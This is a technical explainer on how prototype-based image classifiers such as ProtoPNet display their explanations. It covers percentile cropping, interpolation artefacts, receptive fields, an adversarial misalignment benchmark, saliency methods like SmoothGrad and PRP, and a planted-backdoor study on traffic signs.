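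The cell with 4.8 survives the cut in the original map but not in the altered one, even though its value is the same in both and only 0.1 less than that of a cell that stays. Once it is removed, a reader cannot distinguish it from a cell with no similarity at all. In ProtoPNet this does not hide anything that affected the score, because only the best cell counts. But in ProtoPool, a later model in which classes can share prototypes, the score is the highest value in the map minus the average of the map, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* explains. This gives 6.0 − 1.26 = 4.74 for the original example and 6.0 − 1.34 = 4.66 for the altered one. All 49 cells contribute to ProtoPool's score, but a percentile crop of the example shows only three of them. If a map's pixel values are supposed to add up to the score, as Shapley values do, the values left after a cut no longer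 will.

### Detail that comes from the interpolation

The network computed only 49 values for the heat map, although the map appears to give each pixel of the photograph its own. Cubic interpolation produced the other fifty thousand by mixing, for each pixel, the 16 nearest cells in fixed proportions. This mixing doesn't depend on the plumage under the pixel, so if the edge of a heat map follows the outline of a wing, it does so by coincidence.

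Cubic interpolation can even move the peak. Take four cells in a row with the values 1, 6, 6 and 1. Halfway between the two middle cells, a common version of the method gives the four values weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, and the result is

$$\frac{-1+54+54-1}{16} = 6.625$$

The brightest point of the heat map has a higher value than any the network computed, and it lies on the border between two cells, where there is no latent patch. Bilinear interpolation cannot exceed the highest cell value because it mixes only the four nearest cells and gives none of them a negative weight. The choice of interpolation method alone can therefore shift the crop.

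*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) concludes that any gradient a viewer perceives in the overlay is likely an artefact of the enlargement, except in networks with a much finer final grid, such as those built to outline objects. Carmichael and colleagues add that the smooth maps lead non-experts to think the program has estimated the importance of individual pixels. Colouring the 49 squares without smoothing would avoid that impression but make the picture uglier. Showing real detail smaller than a cell requires methods that trace the score back through the network's layers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses one of these, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), in place of the enlarged map.

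### Different studies cut at different heights

Researchers who test these displays use different cutoffs for the highlighted region. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) change the pixels outside a prototype's region and check whether the match changes. They set the cutoff at the 90th percentile and attribute this figure to ProtoPNet, but the ProtoPNet paper uses the 95th. Xu-Darme and colleagues use the 98th, which selects only 2% of the image, because their test blanks out the selected pixels and blanking larger areas might produce images unlike any in the network's training data.

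| Study | Percentile | Enlargement | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 95th | cubic | rectangle |
| Sacha and colleagues | 90th | bilinear | surviving pixels in the definition and in training, rectangle in the benchmark |
| Xu-Darme and colleagues | 98th | cubic, for the upsampling display | surviving pixels |

The 90th-percentile region has five times the area of the 98th-percentile one, and drawing a rectangle adds an amount that varies from map to map. The region's size affects measured misalignment, which Sacha and colleagues define as the largest change in the similarity map that altering pixels outside the region can cause. In any map, ProtoPNet's 95th-percentile region lies inside their 90th-percentile region, so ProtoPNet's cut allows every alteration that theirs does, as well as others. Misalignment measured with ProtoPNet's cut would therefore be at least as large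 as with theirs.

The effect of the cut on object overlap is harder to predict. Xu-Darme and colleagues count a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of its pixels lie on the bird, which at their cut, the 98th percentile, means fewer than about 50 pixels. Suppose the top 2% of a map falls entirely on a branch, and the next 8% includes 300 pixels on the bird. The patch is irrelevant with a cut at the 98th percentile but not at the 90th, where 300 of its 5,018 pixels, or 6%, are on the bird. Two studies with different cuts could therefore report different shares of irrelevant prototypes for the same model.

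An alternative is to cut the map at a fixed value. The supplement to Zhu and colleagues' *Interpretable Image Classification* (2025) includes evaluation code that normalizes the similarity maps and keeps everything above a set threshold, so a broad match can keep more pixels than a narrow one. The crop reflects the strength of a match only if the normalization preserves differences in strength between maps. If each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a weak match looks just like a strong one again.

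No published study appears to have varied the percentile on its own and reported how the conclusions change. The closest is *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024), which compares rectangles with whole similarity maps. FunnyBirds is a collection of computer-drawn birds assembled from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. Because the birds are artificial, a program can remove one part at a time and record how far the total score for the bird's class falls. It then checks whether the parts that the display marks as important are the ones whose removal lowers the score most.

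In one of their examples, the rectangle for a single prototype covers almost the whole bird, and the eyes get an importance of 333 when they should get 0. Over the whole test, the score for ranking the parts correctly was 0.75 with rectangles and 0.83 with whole maps. The score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the marked and the measured importance, so the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.66. Opłatek and colleagues first reported a far larger improvement, from 0.24 to 0.73, but most of it came from an error in the benchmark's code, which they found and corrected.

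Rectangles did better on three other scores, which measure whether a display includes all the parts that matter, reaching 0.91 on one of them against 0.84 for whole maps. Opłatek and colleagues attribute this to the rectangles' size, since a display that marks nearly the whole bird will rarely leave out an important part. The program fills each rectangle evenly with the map's highest value multiplied by the prototype's weight, whereas whole maps keep their own varying values. The whole maps' gain in correlation could therefore come from removing the cut, removing the box or keeping the uneven values, and the experiment does not separate these.

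## How much the score depends on pixels outside the highlighted patch

The network computes each latent patch from an area much larger than the patch's own cell. This area, called the receptive field, consists of all the input pixels that can affect the patch. In most prototype models, it is the whole photograph for every cell. The percentile crop is nonetheless drawn as if a latent patch described the pixels directly beneath its cell.

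### How a receptive field grows

A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter computes each cell from 3 × 3 values in the layer below. Each of those values depends on 3 × 3 values one layer further down, and because neighbouring windows overlap, together they cover a 5 × 5 region. Each further 3 × 3 layer adds 2 to the region's width.

Stride and pooling make the field grow much faster. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves between one output and the next. After a layer with a stride of 2, neighbouring cells lie two pixels apart, so every later filter reaches twice as far across the photograph. Pooling replaces each small block of values with a single one, usually the highest, and normally has a stride of 2 as well. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the total width for a network whose *L* layers form a single chain.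 If layer *l* has filter width *k* and stride *s*, then

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in the layer's input. VGG-16, an older network used with ProtoPNet, is regular enough to work out by hand. It has five blocks of 3 × 3 convolutions, and each block ends with 2 × 2 pooling.

| Block | Distance between cells | Convolutions | Pixels they add | Pixels pooling adds | Width so far |
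|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 48 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 96 | 16 | 212 |

ProtoPNet's own extra layers use 1 × 1 filters, so they don't enlarge the receptive field. The *receptive field* software library by the same researchers gives the same 212 pixels for VGG-16, but 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, both wider than the 224-pixel photograph.

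Windows of cells near the edge of the photograph extend partly outside it. Carmichael and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the photograph that each cell's window covers and average it over the grid. In VGG-16, the central cell's window covers 90% of the photograph and a corner cell's covers 30%, and the mean is 52.5%. The mean is 70.4% for VGG-19, which has three more convolutions. It is 100% for most of the networks in earlier prototype models, because a window of 483 pixels covers the whole photograph even from a corner. Carmichael and colleagues say VGG-19 has the lowest mean of the networks that earlier papers evaluated, although their own figure for VGG-16 is lower.

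### A map that points to the wrong corner

A large receptive field shows only that distant pixels can affect a cell. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger result that an enlarged map can highlight pixels with no effect. Unlike Carmichael and colleagues' transposed grid, its example uses only two ordinary convolutions.

Each of the two layers has one 3 × 3 filter, with a weight of 1 in its top left position and 0 everywhere else. The filter therefore copies the value one row above and one column to the left of the position it is centred on. Both layers surround their input with a border of zeros, called padding. The first layer has a stride of 1 and the second a stride of 2. The input is a picture of 3 × 3 pixels in which only the top left pixel is active:

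$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

1. In the first layer, the filter centred on the middle cell copies the top left pixel, so the middle cell becomes 1. At the other eight positions the filter copies a zero from the picture or the padding.
2. In the second layer, the stride of 2 means that the filter stops only at the four corners. At the top left, top right and bottom left it copies padding, so those outputs are 0.
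3. At the bottom right, the filter copies the middle cell, so that output is 1.

If a program enlarges the 2 × 2 output to 3 × 3, the bottom right corner is the brightest. But the output depends only on the top left pixel, so changing the bottom right pixel has no effect on it.

The receptive field of the active output is five pixels wide, by the formula above, and centred on the bottom right pixel, so it just reaches the correct pixel at the top left. But it also contains every other pixel of the picture, so a display that outlined it would be accurate but wouldn't help a reader.

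In a deeper network such shifts can accumulate. A latent patch in VGG-16 could in principle respond only to a pixel about 105 pixels from the centre of its window, nearly half the width of the photograph. This would require many successive layers to learn filters that shift in the same direction. ProtoPNet's training objective neither prevents nor encourages this, since it ignores the position of a match. The proof therefore shows that the architecture does not guarantee a correct map, but it does not show that the maps of trained networks are usually wrong.

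The pixels in a cell's receptive field do not all count about equally, so the cell does not necessarily lose its link to a place when the field becomes the whole image. This contradicts Wolf and colleagues' further argument that real networks lose the link after a few layers because their receptive fields become that large.

### The part of the field that has a noticeable effect

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how strongly each pixel affects a cell using the partial derivative, the change in the cell's value for a very small change in the pixel. They call the region where this effect is not negligible the effective receptive field.

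Pixels near the centre have more effect because more routes lead from them to the cell. For a single row of pixels and three layers of filters three values wide, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from those pixels are

$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes to the cell and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has 49 times the effect of a corner pixel.

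With more layers, this profile approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For *n* layers of equal weights and filter width *k*, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, σ is about 3.7 pixels, so the region within two standard deviations of the centre is about 15 pixels wide, in a receptive field 41 pixels wide. For 80 layers, the region is about 29 pixels wide and the receptive field 161. The effective field takes up a shrinking share of the full field as layers are added, because its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to that number.

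Trained networks only roughly satisfy the assumptions behind this formula, so Luo and colleagues also measured two networks. The first, which labels the contents of street scenes, had a receptive field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, when it covered about 7% of the receptive field's area. The second, which classifies 32-pixel images, had a receptive field 74 pixels wide. Training enlarged its effective field, but that field still did not fill the image.

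These results partly support the displays, since they suggest that a latent patch depends mainly on pixels near its own position. But those pixels can still cover a large area. An effective field 150 pixels across would cover 35% of a 224-pixel photograph, seven times the area that ProtoPNet's 95th-percentile cut keeps. The street-scene network is only a rough guide to the size of the field in a bird classifier.

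Researchers also have to choose where to draw the boundary of the effective field. In part of their work, Luo and colleagues drew it where a pixel's effect drops to about 4.6% of the central pixel's. Many pixels lie beyond any such boundary, and their small effects can add up. A 90th-percentile cut leaves out nine pixels for every one it keeps. If each excluded pixel had a ninth of the effect of a kept pixel, the two groups would have the same total effect.

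An experiment by Carmichael and colleagues is consistent with this pattern of a strong centre and wide, weak surroundings. They started with an image of random pixels and restored a photograph's own pixels one at a time, beginning with those the upsampling display ranked highest. In their VGG-19 model, the similarity score had recovered by 85% on average over the whole process, so most of the recovery must have happened early. But the score did not recover fully until 92.9% of the pixels had been restored. Random pixels disrupt the score more than any real photographic background would, so the experiment may exaggerate the influence of the surroundings.

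### Changing only what lies outside the box

The misalignment benchmark that Sacha and colleagues introduced in 2023 treats each CUB test photograph as follows:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score and draw the rectangle around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map.
2. For every pixel outside the rectangle, compute the direction of change that would lower this score.
3. Move those pixels by up to 0.01 in that direction and leave the pixels inside the rectangle alone.
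4. Repeat this 40 times, without letting any pixel move more than 0.4 from its original value.

This procedure, projected gradient descent, is a standard way to make adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network. A change of 0.4 is two fifths of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but closer to a tenth of the range on the standardized values that networks usually take as input.

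The benchmark then compares the original photograph *x* with the altered one *x′*. Write *b* for the rectangle, *g* for the prototype's similarity score and *r* for the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than this one. Three measures, each averaged over the test photographs, describe what happened to the prototype:

$$\text{location change}=1-\frac{|b(x)\cap b(x')|}{|b(x)\cup b(x')|}$$

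$$\text{activation change}=\frac{g(x)-g(x')}{g(x)}$$

$$\text{rank change}=r(x')-r(x)$$

If a 64 × 64 pixel square moves nine pixels sideways, the location change is about 25%. If a score falls from 6.0 to 4.5, the activation change is 25%. A rank change of 5 means that five more prototypes from other classes now score higher. A fourth measure is the loss of classification accuracy.

Sacha and colleagues trained four kinds of model on CUB with the same starting network, ResNet-34, and averaged the results of three training runs for each. They tested only two of the four, ProtoPNet and TesNet, on Stanford Cars. TesNet (2021) scores a match by projecting the latent patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them.

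| Photographs | Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| CUB | TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| CUB | ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| CUB | ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| Cars | ProtoPNet | 35.3% | 28.4% | 6.4 | 88.1% | 78.1% |
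| Cars | TesNet | 15.3% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 86.6% |

The score of ProtoPNet's best-matching prototype fell by almost a quarter on birds and more than a quarter on cars, although no pixel inside its rectangle had changed. ProtoPool's rectangles moved furthest, and ProtoTree lost the most accuracy. TesNet did best on the three measures of the prototype, but its accuracy on birds fell by one percentage point more than ProtoPool's.

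### What the four measures can tell apart

The activation changes are hard to compare between models because each model uses its own formula to turn closeness into a score. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm that is very steep near a perfect match. If ε is 0.0001 and an altered background raises the squared distance between a latent patch and a prototype from 0.0015 to 0.01, ProtoPNet's score falls from 6.4 to 4.6, or by 28%. If both vectors have length 1, the same change lowers their cosine similarity from 0.99925 to 0.995, or by only 0.4%.

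Sacha and colleagues reached a similar explanation by experiment. They retrained TesNet without the special terms in its training objective, and its activation change fell slightly, from 3.4% to 2.2% and then 1.6%. They concluded that the similarity function was probably the main reason for TesNet's good results. But the formula's steepness cannot be the whole reason. A logarithm preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot have caused ProtoPNet's rank change of 13.5, compared with 2.9 for TesNet. ProtoTree's activation change is small, but its rank change of 12.7 is large for a model with about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet.

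The fall in accuracy is a poor measure of misalignment because the attack protects only one prototype's rectangle and may change everything else, including the patches that other prototypes match. If the protected prototype matches a woodpecker's head, for example, the attack can alter the wing. Accuracy could therefore fall even in a model where every latent patch depended only on the pixels beneath it. The rectangle could also move in such a model, because the other cells of the similarity map would change. Only the score would be safe, provided that the rectangle contained all the pixels beneath the best cell. The activation change therefore comes closest to measuring whether the score depends on pixels outside the rectangle.

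A smaller receptive field seems to make the score depend less on pixels outside the patch. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, ProtoPNet's activation change on birds fell from 23.7% to 7.0% and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.2. They attribute the improvement to VGG's narrower receptive field. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of receptive field size, because the two networks also differ in other ways. Accuracy still fell from 71.0% to 64.9%.

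### How much weight a worst case can bear

No camera produces such images, because the attack coordinates tens of thousands of small changes, all chosen to lower the score. Image classifiers without prototypes are also vulnerable to such attacks. A real change of background, such as from reeds to open water, might barely affect the score. The 23.7% therefore doesn't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from outside the box. A pixel that has almost no effect on its own can still contribute to the attack's total effect.

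The benchmark refutes the strict reading of the display, that the pixels inside the box alone determine the score. For these models, two photographs can be identical inside the box and have clearly different scores. The measured falls are also a lower limit on the worst case, since a better search within the same limits could only find larger ones. A large activation change therefore proves misalignment, but a small one may only mean that the search failed or that the score is insensitive.

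In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models built on vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other through attention, so each patch's receptive field is the whole picture from the first attention layer. For InfoDisent (2024), the score and the location of the highlighted box barely changed (by 0.11% and 0.37%), yet the model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%.

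In Janusz and colleagues' own model, ProtoQuant, the activation changed by 0.07% on a transformer and 6.8% on a convolutional network. The prototypes' scores are probabilities that sum to 1, and a probability close to 1 changes little. If the top prototype's lead in the underlying calculation shrinks from 6.9 to 5.0, for instance, its score falls only from 0.999 to 0.993. The transformer version's accuracy fell by only 0.35 points, which is better evidence than the small activation change that its decisions withstand this attack.

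### Removing the surroundings instead of attacking them

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) take each region that a transformer model gives as its explanation, pass it through the network with all other patches removed, and measure how well the model still classifies. They then retrain the last layers on isolated regions to see how much of the lost performance the model can recover.

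In a second test, they paint over everything except the region and record how much the region's evidence changes. Then they paint over only the region and record how much evidence remains. The table shows results for four models on CUB, with the average colour as paint. PDiscoFormer (2024) divides the object into a fixed set of parts.

| Model | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Evidence changed without surroundings | Evidence left without the region |
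|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |

Every model lost at least 32 points of accuracy when given only its highlighted regions. Some of that loss comes from the unfamiliar input, since PDiscoFormer regained nearly all of the lost accuracy after retraining. ProtoPNet regained less than a third, so its regions seem to lack much of the information the original model used.

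ProtoViT (2024) looks well aligned by the earlier measures. Its activation change in Janusz and colleagues' table is 2.9%, and removing the surroundings changes its evidence by only 9.8%. But its regions alone are almost useless for telling 200 species apart. This is partly due to their size, because accuracy rose to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT the regions from their own model. That is still 38 points below its accuracy on whole pictures. A small change in evidence can apparently matter a great deal when similar species have close scores.

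The last column could be misleading if every picture, even a blank one, produced some evidence. Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier provides a check, because they tested it both with ordinary attention and with each part encoded separately. After they painted over a part with the average colour, 86.0% of the evidence for it remained with ordinary attention, compared with 5.9% with separate encoding. Using blurring or noise instead gave similar contrasts, although with blurring 18.8% remained under separate encoding.

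The ProtoPNet in this audit uses a transformer, so its figures do not apply directly to the convolutional versions. Attention can connect distant patches as directly as neighbouring ones, whereas in a convolutional network, fewer paths connect patches that are farther apart. Convolutional prototype models may therefore depend less on pixels far from the highlighted patch than this model does.

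## Gradient and relevance-propagation maps for a prototype

A program can trace the similarity score back to the pixels that produced it instead of enlarging the similarity map. It starts with the value at the best-matching cell, the only value used in the decision, and works back through the network's layers to the photograph. The result is a saliency map with a value for every pixel. This method doesn't assume that a cell describes the pixels beneath it, so the map can mark pixels anywhere in the cell's receptive field, including in separate regions.

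Xu-Darme and colleagues tried two ways of making these maps, SmoothGrad multiplied by the input and Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). They applied each method to both the source image and the new photograph, then cropped the maps.

### Gradients averaged over noisy copies

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which consists of the partial derivative of the score with respect to each colour value of each pixel. Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the derivatives for a single pixel still changed a great deal. Their remedy is to average the gradient over *n* copies of the photograph *x*, each with its own random noise *g*:

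$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}(x+g_k)$$

Smilkov and colleagues used this for class scores. They got the clearest maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Xu-Darme and colleagues use it for a prototype's similarity score *s*:

1. Make ten copies of the photograph and add random noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the range of pixel values.
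2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the similarity at the cell that matched best in the original, and average the ten gradients.
3. Multiply the averaged gradient by the photograph's own pixel values.
4. Average the red, green and blue results at each pixel, take the absolute value, and blur the map with a 5 × 5 filter to even out isolated peaks left by pooling.

The multiplication in step 3 turns a sensitivity into a contribution. In a weighted sum, the gradient for a pixel is its weight, but the pixel adds its weight times its value to the total. However, a pixel with the value 0 can never appear on the map. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map would never highlight if 0 stands for black. Many networks take standardized values, where 0 stands for roughly the average colour of the training photographs, so mid-toned plumage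 would fade from the map instead. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map when the gradient contains none.

*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise SmoothGrad adds pushes some pixels outside the range of values a photograph can have. It estimates that these samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

### Why the plain gradient is blank on the source image

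Prototypes create a difficulty that class scores do not. Write **z** for the latent patch at the best-matching cell and **p** for the prototype. Differentiating ProtoPNet's similarity formula gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \mathbf{z}}=-\,\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\,(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p})}{(d^2+1)(d^2+\varepsilon)}$$

After projection, **z** equals **p** on the source image, so this derivative is zero. The pixel gradient is this derivative multiplied by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so it is also zero. The plain gradient map is therefore blank for the patch shown as the prototype.

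The zero derivative is correct, because the score is at its maximum, and a very small step in any direction from the top of a smooth peak barely changes the score. But the peak is very narrow. If ε is 0.0001, the length of the derivative is 0 at distance 0, about 100 at distance 0.01, about 20 at 0.1 and about 3 at 0.5. ProtoTree's original formula uses plain distance in the exponent, so it has a sharp point at distance 0 and no derivative there. With squared distance, the derivative at that point is zero.

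Adding noise avoids the blank map because the latent patch of a noisy copy no longer equals the prototype, so each copy yields a gradient that points back towards the prototype. But averaging these gradients can make the map blank again. If one copy moves the patch by 0.1 in some direction and another moves it by 0.1 the opposite way, their derivatives are equal and opposite, so they cancel. If the network responded to noise linearly, the average would shrink towards zero as the number of copies grew, and whatever remained after ten copies would be due to chance.

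Real networks are not linear, and 20% noise makes every copy visibly grainy, so the latent patches probably all shift in a similar direction. The averaged gradient then marks the pixels where changes would best undo the effect of the grain. These may well be the pixels that made the patch match the prototype, but the method does not guarantee it.

### How PRP shares out the score

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues introduced PRP in *This looks more like that* (2021, journal version 2023). It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the network's inputs. Each unit passes its relevance down to its own inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The shares that a unit passes down add up to 1, which is how *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) defines conservation of relevance. The pixels' values therefore add up to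 the similarity score, apart from the effect of small constants in the formulas. On the source image that score is at its maximum, so PRP still has relevance to distribute even though the gradient is zero.

PRP starts by giving the whole score to the best-matching cell and nothing to the other 48. It then has to divide the score among the numbers in that cell's latent patch. Ordinary LRP has no rule for a distance, so Gautam and colleagues wrote one. Number *c* of the patch receives

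$$R_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k+\varepsilon}\,s,\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{1}{(z_c-p_c)^2+\varepsilon}$$

so the numbers that agree best with the prototype get the most. Take a patch of three numbers, (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), and a prototype (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, and the similarity score is 1.75. The rule gives 76% of it to the first number, 19% to the second and 5% to the third, or 1.33, 0.34 and 0.08.

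This rule assigns relevance by how closely two numbers agree, regardless of their size. If a number measures some marking and is near 0 in both the patch and the prototype, the marking's absence from both gets as much relevance as its presence in both would. On the source image all the differences are 0, so the rule splits the score evenly. With 128 numbers and a score of 9.21, each gets 0.072. The rest of the map then depends only on the photograph, the cell and the earlier layers.

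In the convolutional layers, PRP counts only contributions that raised a unit's value. An input *i* with value *x* receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_k(x_kw_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

where *w* is the weight between input and unit, and the plus sign means that negative products count as 0. Suppose that the first number of the patch above, with its value of 0.5 and relevance of 1.33, is a weighted sum of three inputs:

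| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, basic LRP rule | Relevance, PRP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.596 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.798 | 0.443 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.064 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | 1.330 | 1.330 |

The basic rule divides each contribution by the total of 0.5, and gives input C a negative relevance because it lowered the value. PRP divides the positive contributions by their own total of 0.9 and ignores C. This produces cleaner maps, but a pixel that opposed the match looks the same as one that had no effect.

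The layer that takes in the pixels needs another rule, because pixel values can be negative after standardization. This rule measures each pixel from the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and from the highest if the weight is negative, so no share can be negative. A black pixel can then receive relevance through a negative weight, even if black is stored as 0. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten copies.

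### Methods that turn out to be nearly the same

Several saliency methods with different names give nearly the same map on networks built with ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative values with 0. The basic LRP rule shows why. Suppose that a unit with value *a* has relevance *a* × *g*, where *g* is the output's gradient with respect to that unit. The rule passes input *i* the amount

$$\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_jg_j=x_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j$$

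The values *a* cancel, and the remaining sum is the gradient for input *i*. If relevance equals value times gradient in one layer, the same is true in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. The whole procedure is therefore equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

This holds exactly only if the network has no bias terms, and most real networks have them. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite such results, which also cover Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, as their reason for testing only two methods. PRP gives a different map because it discards negative contributions and because its rule for the distance layer passes on the full score in the one case where the gradient is zero.

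### Planted shortcuts that the original display hid

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph. Gautam and colleagues therefore gave ProtoPNet a shortcut to learn and looked for it in the maps. They used American traffic signs in five classes, with ten prototypes per class, and put a small yellow square resembling a sticky note on stop signs in the training set. All the stop signs had the square in one version, and half did in another. In a third, a "backdoor" attack, 15% of the stop signs had the square and were mislabeled "speed limit".

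They then looked at the upsampling displays for prototypes that seemed to show the square, removed those prototypes and refitted the last layer. If the displays were right, this should have removed the shortcut. The figures give the share of stop signs that the model classified correctly:

| Training set | Stop signs tested | As trained | Suspect prototypes removed | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
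| Square on all stop signs | with square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | without | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half | with square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | without | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor | with square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | without | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

When every training stop sign had the square, the model recognised almost no stop signs without it, yet no display clearly highlighted the square. Two of the ten prototypes seemed to show part of it. Removing those two appeared to work, but after Gautam and colleagues refitted the last layer, the model again recognised most stop signs with the square and still missed most without it. The other eight prototypes must have encoded enough about the square for the model to rely on it again.

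For the backdoor model, the displays linked one of the ten speed-limit prototypes to the square. Removing that prototype barely helped, and PRP maps showed that almost all ten responded to the square. In the model trained with the square on half the stop signs, PRP maps marked the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes, seven of them strongly, whereas the enlarged similarity maps spread over its surroundings.

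The backdoor result is the best evidence that the original display misled its readers, because it doesn't depend on trusting PRP. A stop sign with the square differs from an ordinary stop sign only in the square, so the square must cause the wrong answer. With the suspect prototype removed, the model still got 93.5% of these signs wrong. The square could have caused some of these errors by weakening the match with stop-sign prototypes, but either way most of its effect didn't depend on the one prototype that the display had singled out. The accuracy figures for the half-and-half model are weaker evidence, because that model recognised most stop signs with or without the square.

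Since deleting prototypes did not work, Gautam and colleagues used the maps to clean the training data. They drew ten PRP maps for each training stop sign, one per prototype, and used a clustering program to sort the images into two groups. One such program, Co-Reg, separated images with the square from those without it with 99.6% accuracy when half the images had the square and 94.5% when a fifth did. In the backdoor case, its accuracy was 99.4%. The PRP maps therefore contain clear information about the square. But they were compared only with ordinary LRP maps of the class score, not with the enlarged similarity maps of the original display, so the clustering does not show how much of this information the original display already contained.

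They also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In PASCAL VOC 2007, 15% to 20% of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the upsampling display highlighted a corner containing both grass and the watermark, so a reader could not tell which mattered. The PRP map put high relevance on the lettering.

Results on bird photographs have been more mixed. When *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* reimplemented PRP in 2022, the maps for a western grebe traced the edges of the upper body, which seemed more precise than the original display. For a red-breasted merganser, PRP highlighted the beak, although the prototype showed the back of the head. In most samples, the maps tended to highlight the nearest strong edges.

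### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map that favours edges is suspect, because finding edges requires no trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the output of a simple edge detector can look strikingly like some saliency maps, and proposed two checks. The parameter-randomisation check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The label-randomisation check trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. In either check, a map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned.

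Plain gradients passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. With gradient times input, the positive and negative signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so the maps stayed similar when compared by absolute value. Xu-Darme and colleagues take the absolute value of their SmoothGrad maps, which discards the signs, the part of the map that responded most clearly to the check.

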